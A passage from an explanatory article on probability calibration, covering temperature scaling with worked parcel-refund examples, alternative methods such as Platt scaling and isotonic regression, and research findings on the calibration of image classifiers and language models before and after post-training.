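
pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With T = 2, this means taking square roots. For the damaged parcel, the square roots of 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04 are 0.80, 0.46, 0.33 and 0.20, which add up to 1.79. The refund's probability becomes 0.80 / 1.79 = 0.45, the same as when the logits were halved. A program that reads the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D can apply the formula before or after rescaling them to add up to 1, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

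Many other formulas would make probabilities less extreme, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives one reason to prefer temperature scaling. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It therefore adds the required amount of uncertainty while otherwise changing the probabilities as little as possible.

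### A fit by hand

Suppose the parcel company has 200 labelled answers to yes/no questions. The model assigned a probability of 0.95 to 100 of them, and 76 of those were right. It assigned 0.99 to the other 100, and 85 of those were right. The logits of these two probabilities are 2.944 and 4.595.

If each group had its own T, the first would need 2.944 / 1.153 = 2.55, because an accuracy of 0.76 has a logit of 1.153. The second would need 4.595 / 1.735 = 2.65, because an accuracy of 0.85 has a logit of 1.735. Temperature scaling uses a single T for both groups, and the table shows the average NLL for several candidates.

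| T | 0.95 becomes | 0.99 becomes | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 2.61 | 0.755 | 0.853 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.822 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.715 | 0.528 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The best temperature is about 2.61, which brings the two probabilities to within half a percentage point of the observed accuracies. The uncorrected model got 161 of the 200 answers right, but its NLL was higher than if it had reported 0.5 every time, because NLL heavily penalizes its 39 confident mistakes.

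To find the minimum without trying many values, set the derivative of the NLL to zero. For these 200 answers, that gives

2.944 × (76 − 100 × p₁) + 4.595 × (85 − 100 × p₂) = 0

where p₁ and p₂ are the corrected probabilities. Each bracket is the number of right answers in a group minus the number that the corrected probability implies. The left side is −7.2 at T = 2.5 and 22.3 at T = 3, so the solution lies between them. At the midpoint, 2.75, it is 8.3, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 2.75. At 2.625 it is 0.75, and a few more halvings arrive at 2.61. This is the bisection method, one of several that work here. Guo and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and scikit-learn uses an algorithm published by Brent in 1973.

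With this T, a corrected probability of 0.9 requires a reported probability of about 0.997. On ordinary orders, the program would have acted on all 200 answers before the correction, and the 39 mistakes would have cost 390 units. After the correction, it sends all 200 answers to a reviewer, which costs 200 units.

### Why the fit has one solution

Write β for 1/T. If the correct option in some case is y, the NLL for that case is

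ln Σⱼ exp(β × zⱼ) − β × z_y

The second term is linear in β. Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative of the first term is the variance of the logits when each option is weighted by its corrected probability. A variance is never negative, so the NLL is convex in β and has no local minimum other than the global one. The NLL is not convex in T, because it flattens out as T grows, but each T corresponds to one β, so there is still only one minimum to find.

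At the temperature T that minimizes NLL, the actual NLL equals the NLL expected if the corrected probabilities were true. If 0.95 and 0.99 were the true chances of being right, the 200 answers would have an average NLL of about 0.127, but their actual average is 0.729. Raising T increases the expected NLL, and at T = 2.61 the expected and actual values are both 0.487.

Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues that instead chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy. For the 200 answers, this gives an average confidence of 0.805 and a T of 2.60, almost the same as before. Neither this condition nor the earlier one guarantees calibration at every level of confidence, since errors at one level can offset errors at another.

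Temperature scaling minimises the NLL, which is usually the same loss the model was trained to minimise. The standard explanation for why this still improves calibration is that the model overfitted during training. A large network can keep lowering its loss on the training data by becoming more confident, while the temperature is a single number fitted to new data, so it has little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro consider this explanation incomplete, because theoretical work on simpler models has found that calibration doesn't steadily worsen as models get larger.

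### When the fit runs away

If every answer in the calibration set is right, there is no best T. Lowering T always raises the probability of the correct answers, so the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every probability goes to 1. This would be appropriate if the model never made mistakes, but more often the calibration set is too small. A model that is calibrated at 0.9 will get 20 out of 20 answers right about 12% of the time, and temperature scaling would then make it overconfident by raising its probabilities from 0.9 to nearly 1.

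A single wrong answer is enough to stop T from falling to zero. Mattei and Loureiro also suggest smoothing the fit slightly, or requiring T to be at least 1 so that the correction can never make the model more confident. Requiring T ≥ 1 also rules out correcting an underconfident model. If the logits favour wrong answers on average, T grows without limit, because the NLL is lowest when the logits are ignored.

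### What stays the same

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps the options in the same order, so the top answer and the model's accuracy don't change. For yes/no questions, this means every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. The cases also keep their order by probability of "yes", so the AUROC doesn't change.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that always keeps the top answer. The general linear correction, matrix scaling, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each option. With four options, this requires fitting 20 numbers instead of a single temperature. Dirichlet calibration does the same with the log-probabilities. Both can correct a model that favours one option too much, which a single temperature can't do, but they may change the top answer.

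With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two cases:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

A higher temperature raises weak options more than strong ones, relative to the top option. In the first case, two moderately weak options both gain on the top answer. In the second, one option was already almost level with the top answer, so it gains little. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four options, where one answer has a probability of 0.40 and the other three have 0.20 each. That answer moves from second place to first at T = 0.3 and to last at T = 3.

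An operator therefore cannot always get the same result by leaving the probabilities alone and adjusting the cutoff. If T = 3 is the right correction and the threshold is 0.42, the program should act on the second case but not the first. No cutoff on the uncorrected confidence can do this, because any cutoff that lets the second case through also lets the first through. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, very few cases are likely to change order in practice.

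Raising the temperature moves each probability toward 0.5, but it can also move the average of several probabilities away from 0.5. Suppose a company estimates the share of parcels that deserve a refund by averaging the probabilities of "yes", and three parcels have probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.30. The average is 0.53 at T = 1 and 0.57 at T = 2. Mattei and Loureiro warn of such effects on class proportions.

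### The temperature setting for text generation

Many language-model interfaces have a setting also called temperature, which applies the same formula to the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary each time the model generates a token. Users adjust it by feel, without labelled data, to make text more or less varied. Temperature scaling for calibration fits T to labelled answers and uses it to compute probabilities, while the program still takes the top answer.

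Setting the sampling temperature to 2.61 to correct the overconfidence in the worked example would make a model that had put 0.95 on "yes" answer "no" in about a quarter of its runs. The frequencies of the sampled answers would match the corrected probabilities, but each answer would be less reliable. A program that reads token probabilities should use the same sampling temperature during calibration and in use. If a provider applies the sampling temperature before reporting the probabilities, changing it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logits and makes the fitted T wrong.

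For texts of more than one token, applying a temperature at each token generally gives different results from applying it to the probabilities of whole texts, which would require a sum over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model of two-token texts in which, over some range, lowering the sampling temperature makes the output more varied. The lower temperature makes one first token more likely, and the second token is hardest to predict after that one.

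### Probabilities stated in words

When a model writes "0.9", the program can convert it to a logit and fit T as before. If the question has four options and the model gives only its confidence in its chosen answer, the program fits T to the yes/no question of whether that answer is right. The correction then pulls confidence toward 0.5 rather than 1/4, so at T = 2.61 a stated confidence of 0.40 rises to 0.46. With probabilities for all four options, a T above 1 never raises the highest one.

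Rounding can produce a stated probability of exactly 1, whose logit is infinite and stays infinite whatever T divides it by. If one such answer in the calibration set is wrong, the NLL is infinite for every T, and the fit fails. The usual remedy is to replace extreme probabilities before converting them to logits. Scikit-learn adds a tiny constant before taking the logarithm, and *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, which recalibrates predictions of missed dental appointments, limits probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999.

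The choice of limit can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to 100 answers, and 90 of them are right. If the program replaces the 1s with 0.99, fitting T to these answers alone gives 2.1. If it uses 0.999999 instead, T is 6.3. Both values bring the 100 answers to 0.9, which matches their accuracy. But the same T also applies to every other answer, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.80 when T is 2.1 and 0.61 when T is 6.3.

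A probability rounded to 1.00 could have been anything above 0.995. With a T of 2.61, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1, a range that includes the thresholds for both ordinary and expensive orders. It may be better to leave such answers out of the fit and assign each one a probability equal to the share of them that were right in the calibration set.

### Interfaces that reveal only comparisons

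Some providers hide token probabilities but offer logit bias, which lets users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses logit bias to fit T for yes/no questions. To test whether the probability of "yes" is at least 0.9, the program subtracts 2.20, the logit of 0.9, from the logit of "yes" and requests the most likely token. The model answers "yes" only if its original logit for "yes" exceeded that for "no" by at least 2.20.

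Repeating this with different thresholds would eventually determine the probability, but it would take several calls per case. Plaud and colleagues make only one comparison per labelled case, with a threshold drawn at random. This is enough because the NLL is a weighted average of the losses from decisions at all possible thresholds. Each comparison gives the loss at one threshold, so a suitably weighted average over many cases estimates the NLL for any T.

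On any finite set of cases, the simplest version of this estimate shrinks to zero as T grows, although the true NLL approaches 0.693. Fitting may therefore produce a T that is far too large. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by measuring each cost relative to the cost of always reporting 0.5. They also draw more thresholds near 0 and 1, where confident mistakes make the estimate noisy.

The tests used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on yes/no reading questions and exam questions split into yes/no questions. With 1,024 original questions for calibration, one comparison per case recovered over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing the hidden logits took five or six calls per case to do about as well. The method requires yes/no answers and an interface that supports logit bias, and there is no proof yet that the fitted T approaches the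 right value as the data grow.

Plaud and colleagues suggest using the fitted T as the sampling temperature in deployment. A program with decision thresholds can instead use T to adjust the threshold. The corrected probability exceeds 0.9 when the original logit exceeds T × 2.20. With T = 2.61, the program subtracts 5.74 from the logit of "yes" and acts if the model still answers "yes". Changing the threshold only requires subtracting a different constant.

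### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning

Temperature scaling is much older than neural networks. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox seems to have used it first, in 1958, to test whether the probabilities given to yes/no events were calibrated. Cox's method predicts the outcome from the logit of the reported probability:

corrected logit = a + b × reported logit

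calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, part of the documentation of a software package for measuring calibration, explains that perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. With a fixed at 0, b is 1/T. A slope below 1 means, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much". In the worked example the slope is 0.38. On 5,000 simulated cases from a calibrated model, calzone estimates a slope of 0.994 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.937 to 1.051, so there is no evidence that the probabilities need correcting.

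Medical researchers still report this number as the calibration slope. *Perioperative risk scores*, a paper on predicting the risks of surgery, gives an example of a slope below 1. A model predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do.

John Platt arrived at nearly the same formula in 1999 for a different purpose. Support vector machines, a popular type of classifier at the time, give a score for how far a case lies from the boundary between two classes. Platt scaling turns this score into a probability by fitting a slope and an intercept:

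p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Guo and colleagues describe temperature scaling as the single-parameter version of Platt scaling. Platt scaling's intercept, b, lets it correct a model that answers "yes" too often or too rarely, but it also changes which reported probability maps to 0.5. If all 200 answers in the worked example were "yes", Platt scaling would match both accuracies exactly, with a = 0.353 and b = 0.115. It would also turn every reported probability between 0.42 and 0.50 from a "no" into a "yes", although the data contain no reports near that range.

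Platt scaling is designed for scores that can be any number. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it can do little to correct overconfidence when applied directly to probabilities, because its S-shaped curve pushes values away from the middle. Converting the probabilities to logits before scaling solves this. Beta calibration goes further by giving ln p and ln(1 − p) separate weights and adding an intercept, so it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

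Platt also found a way to keep the fit from pushing probabilities all the way to 0 or 1. He replaced the label 1 with (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and the label 0 with 1 / (N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. If a model reports 0.9 for 20 cases and the answer is "yes" every time, the target is 21/22, or about 0.95. Temperature scaling with this target gives a T of 0.72, while the original label of 1 would drive T to zero.

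In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng prove that Platt's fitting problem is also convex, and they correct the program he published. They also warn about rounding, which can affect any such fit. When p is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − p to zero, and its logarithm is then infinite. Computing the NLL directly from the logits, as ln(1 + exp(−z)) when the correct answer is "yes", avoids the problem.

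The other two methods don't assume a formula for the relation between reported probabilities and accuracy. Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan used for the charity's letters, replaces each reported probability with the observed share in its bin. Isotonic regression, which they applied to calibration a year later, derives the bins from the data. It sorts the cases by reported probability, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher reported probability has the lower observed share, until the shares never decrease.

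| Method | What it fits for a yes/no question | Fitted numbers | Order of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 1 | unchanged |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | 2 | unchanged if a is positive |
| Beta calibration | a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c | 3 | unchanged if a and b are positive |
| Isotonic regression | steps that never go down | depends on the data | creates ties |
| Histogram binning | one share per bin | number of bins | creates ties, can reverse bins |

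Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order, including ones that no single temperature can fix. But it needs more data than temperature scaling, and scikit-learn recommends it only above roughly 1,000 cases. Its first and last steps can also be exactly 0 and 1, which brings back infinite logarithms, so users often keep its output strictly between those values.

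Tied probabilities reduce the benefit of instance-wise thresholds, because two expensive orders in the same bin get the same decision even if the model originally gave them different probabilities. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered AUROC because it left only about ten different confidence values.

Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and binning all correct one probability at a time. For questions with several options, scikit-learn fits a separate correction for each option against all the others, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the rescaled probabilities may no longer be calibrated. Temperature scaling doesn't need this rescaling because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1.

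## What did Guo and colleagues find in 2017, and has it held up?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no questions. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the networks then in use. They tested LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s, and a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes. The ResNet misclassified fewer test photos than LeNet (28% against 45%), but its ECE was higher (16.5% against 4.9%). Dividing the ResNet's logits by a single fitted number reduced its ECE to 1.3%.

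### The experiments

Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset. Fifteen involved classifying images, such as photos of birds, cars or house numbers, and four involved classifying text by topic or sentiment. They trained each network on one set of cases, fitted the corrections on a second and measured ECE on a third, using 15 equal-width bins. For CIFAR-100, these sets had 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 photos.

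They compared six corrections, four of which were temperature scaling, matrix scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. The fifth, vector scaling, multiplies each option's logit by its own number and adds a constant. The sixth, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, averages over many ways of drawing the bins. The table shows the ECE for some of the combinations.

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Histogram binning |
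|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no solution | 4.36% |
| 20 News (articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |
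| SST Binary (film reviews, positive or negative) | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.93% |
| Reuters (articles, 8 topics) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. It had the lowest ECE of the six methods in 10 of the 15 image combinations and in none of the four text combinations. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that it outperformed all other methods on images.

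Reuters was the exception, where the ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. That network was already right 97% of the time and had little miscalibration to correct. The increase is equivalent to about one of the 2,189 test documents, and the NLL fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.099.

ECE makes the binning methods look better than they were. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced the ResNet's ECE a little but raised its error rate from 22% to 48%. The method corrects each class separately, and with 25,000 calibration photos for 1,000 classes, it had only about 25 examples of each. The corrected probabilities often ranked a different class first, so the ECE of 4.36% measures calibration on a much less accurate set of answers. Temperature scaling can't raise the error rate because it never changes the top answer.

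All 19 models were classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Guo and colleagues did not test generative language models, and the networks they used for text were far smaller and simpler than today's. They also did not assign costs to mistakes, compute a threshold from those costs, or count how many decisions a correction would change. For one CIFAR-100 network, a DenseNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 10.4% to 1.2%, but the gap in the worst bin fell only from 21.5 to 19.4 points. Such a bin may contain very few cases, and Guo and colleagues warn that this measure is very sensitive to how the bins are drawn. Still, a program whose threshold fell in a bin like that could make serious mistakes despite the low ECE.

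### Why one number beat thousands

Temperature scaling is a special case of both vector scaling and matrix scaling, so with unlimited calibration data neither could have a higher NLL than temperature scaling. Vector scaling can give each of the 100 classes its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which amounts to using a single temperature. This suggests why the extra freedom didn't help. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that the logits were too large by roughly the same factor everywhere.

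On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has to fit 10,100 numbers (a 100 × 100 matrix and 100 constants) from 5,000 photos. It overfitted those photos, which increased the ECE on the test set and raised the error rate from 28% to 39%. With ten classes, it needs only 110 numbers, and it did nearly as well as temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues expected any correction with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation (a penalty on large or numerous adjustments). This was too pessimistic. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) introduced a penalty on the constants and on the matrix entries that mix different classes. With this penalty, matrix scaling outperformed temperature scaling "on many occasions", including some with 100 classes. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues fit a temperature first,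 then penalise any further adjustment. The penalty weakens as the amount of calibration data grows, so with little data the result stays close to plain temperature scaling. They report substantial gains over older methods of this type.

The 2017 finding that temperature scaling beat binning has held up better. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tables of data, and judged each correction by how much it improved proper scores such as the Brier score. Smooth corrections, which include temperature scaling, did better than binning.

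### What made the networks overconfident?

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one property of a network at a time:

- **Depth and width.** They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with more layers, or with more filters (pattern detectors) in each layer. Larger networks made fewer mistakes but had a much higher ECE.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration.
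- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty that pulls a network's weights toward zero, and by 2017 many developers used little of it. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing it kept improving calibration well beyond the point where accuracy was best.

They attributed much of this to overfitting. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training NLL only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become more confident than a smaller one.

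A training run on CIFAR-100 showed the effect on new photos. After a planned cut in the learning rate, both the test error and the test NLL dropped sharply. The NLL then began to rise, a sign of overfitting, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the right class more often, even though its estimates of its chance of being right were getting worse.

This is possible because NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 29% of them wrong, which gives an NLL of 0.63. If its confidence rises to 0.95 and its error rate falls to 27%, its NLL rises to 0.85. A developer who keeps the version with the best accuracy will therefore tend to pick an overconfident one. The temperature needed to correct the network in this run rose throughout training.

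Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, though they described "strong effects" on calibration in their conclusion. They left it to future work to explain why these trends harm calibration while improving accuracy. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) linked the rising NLL to test images that the network misclassified. As the weights grew during training, the probabilities for these images became more concentrated on a few classes.

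Size can't be the whole explanation, because much simpler models are overconfident too. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the inputs. They proved that, without regularisation, it is overconfident at every level of confidence above 0.5, even when the data really follow such a formula and there are many more examples than weights. The amount of overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. They note that a penalty on large weights generally reduces the error, which fits the 2017 result on weight decay. Overconfidence is not inevitable, though, since they also constructed a similar model that is underconfident at some levels.

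### Newer image classifiers

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, including the Vision Transformer, which uses an architecture originally designed for language.

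Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the differences between families were too large for size to explain. Training for longer also made models more accurate and less well calibrated. The amount of training data made little difference. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether its developers had pretrained it on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters most.

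They also found that the relation between accuracy and ECE can depend on the number of bins. In one family of models, after temperature scaling, the more accurate models had higher ECE with some bin counts and lower ECE with others. This happens because ECE is biased upward when bins contain few cases, and the bias is larger for less accurate models. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that accurate models are better or worse calibrated, including Guo and colleagues' claim from 2017.

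Minderer and colleagues compared the costs of using two models when a program can skip a case for a fixed fee. One model had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower cost as long as the program skipped no more than 70% of the cases. But the researchers set the share of skipped cases in advance, so the result depended on how each model ranked its answers and not on the probabilities themselves. When a program computes its threshold from costs, the result depends on both the ranking and the probabilities.

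Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image classifier designs were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer that was right 82% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

On ImageNet, however, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves called splines did better than temperature scaling for every architecture. On four medical imaging datasets, most of them much smaller than ImageNet, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable.

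### When the data change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, examined what happens when the test cases differ from the calibration cases. They fitted a temperature on ordinary photos and applied it to copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. They also replaced some of the inputs to a model that predicts ad clicks with random values. For comparison, they tested an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

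| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On photos, the old temperature was better than none, but under heavy distortion most of the calibration error remained. On the advertising data, it made calibration slightly worse. Ensembles did much better on the distorted photos, and five networks gave most of the gain, though running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

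Hekler and colleagues found a clearer case of harm in EVA, another underconfident design. Distorting images lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as the images get worse. If temperature scaling has already removed the underconfidence, the same distortion makes the model overconfident. At the highest level of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

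### Pretrained language models

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) took BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and trained them further as classifiers. On test data like the training data, the models' ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7% without correction, while Guo and colleagues had typically seen 4% to 10%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa to between 0.8% and 1.1%.

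Desai and Durrett then tested the models on the same kinds of question from a different source. For example, a model trained to spot duplicate questions on Quora had to judge whether two tweets meant the same thing. The table shows the results for BERT, including the temperature that would have suited the new data best.

| Question | T fitted on familiar data | Best T for the new data | ECE on new data, uncorrected | ECE on new data with the familiar T |
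|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.03% | 3.61% |
| Do two texts mean the same? | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.51% | 7.15% |
| Which of four endings is most plausible? | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.62% | 12.83% |

The correction worked well only where the two temperatures were close. In the second row, a reported probability of 0.96 becomes 0.91 with the temperature from Quora and 0.75 with the temperature that suits tweets. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would act at 0.91 but ask for a review at 0.75.

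Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains a model to put only 90% of the probability on the correct answer. For RoBERTa, this reduced the ECE on the unfamiliar endings from 11.9% to 2.1%, but raised it on familiar ones from 1.8% to 8.8%. Label smoothing made the model less confident on both, which helped only on the unfamiliar endings, where the model had been overconfident.

BERT and RoBERTa, used in this way, still choose from a fixed list of classes. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested models that generate text, including T5, BART and GPT-2, which is closer to how programs use language models now. They computed the probability of each candidate answer to a question and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. Most of their tests used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering. On a difficult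 set of multiple-choice questions, UnifiedQA was right only 44% of the time, and its ECE was 0.222. (They calculated ECE over all candidate answers, not just the chosen one, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above.) Further training that compared the candidates with one another reduced the ECE to 0.144, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.075. When the model had to find the answer in a passage, temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 0.114 to 0.107.

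Larger models were better calibrated here, contrary to the 2017 trend. Going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters lowered UnifiedQA's ECE on the difficult questions from 0.222 to 0.175. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models have so much training text that a larger model can use its capacity to learn more, whereas a large image classifier soon runs out of new examples.

They also fitted the temperature on different question sets from the ones they tested on. When they combined temperature scaling with other improvements, the fitted T was 1.35, while the best value for the test questions was 1.13, so the correction made an overconfident model underconfident.

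## How far off are language models' probabilities, and how much does one temperature correct?

Pretraining, which teaches a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, leaves many models with fairly well-calibrated probabilities. The training that turns them into assistants usually makes them overconfident. In a 2026 test of six such models, fitting a single temperature to each model cut its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The frontier models of 2026 are harder to assess, partly because token probabilities aren't available for some of them.

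### How training on human feedback disturbs calibration

Jiang and colleagues found that the language models of 2020 were poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported better results for Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt included lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

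Calibration depended heavily on the question format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, the model splits its probability between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. A program that offers "other" as a fallback may have the same problem.

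Kadavath and colleagues then tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answer people prefer when they compare answers. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed them on three sets of questions. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

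OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same contrast in a later model. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. According to the report, post-training (everything done to the model after pretraining) "hurts calibration significantly".

Rewards have this effect because a model earns the most by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that for some kind of question, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A model that always answers A earns 0.70, so training pushes the probability of A toward 1. Pretraining instead minimises NLL, which is lowest on average when the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

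The best temperature differs between models and tasks. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) reports tests of the chat version of Llama 2 7B on about 10,000 yes/no questions about short passages. With one choice of answer tokens, ECE was lowest near T = 1.8 and rose quickly on either side. Venn–Abers prediction, a method based on isotonic regression, did better than temperature scaling when fitted on about 2,500 labelled questions.

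### When models are calibrated over meanings

Reading the probability of a letter works only if the answer fits in one token. For longer answers, the probability of a meaning has to be summed over all the ways of expressing it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.70. They found that pretrained models are often well calibrated by this measure too, although nobody trained them for it.

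Their explanation has three steps:

1. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of its favourite answer a little less likely would lower its average NLL on these questions by about 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help.
2. Pretraining lowers the NLL, so it should already have found any improvement of this kind that is easy to learn.
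3. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model has the necessary information before it starts writing. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, which may be "It's" or "The". So it must already contain an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris.

Only the first step has a complete proof. The other two have proofs of weaker statements, and the rest of the evidence for them is experimental.

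The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical ones. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered straight away. The small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' tests with lettered options. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be good where this prediction was easy, as the explanation implies.

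Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison covered three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further to imitate example answers, which also minimises NLL. The third version was additionally trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, and its calibration was much worse. This suggests that the training objective harms calibration, and that a model can be taught to follow instructions without this harm.

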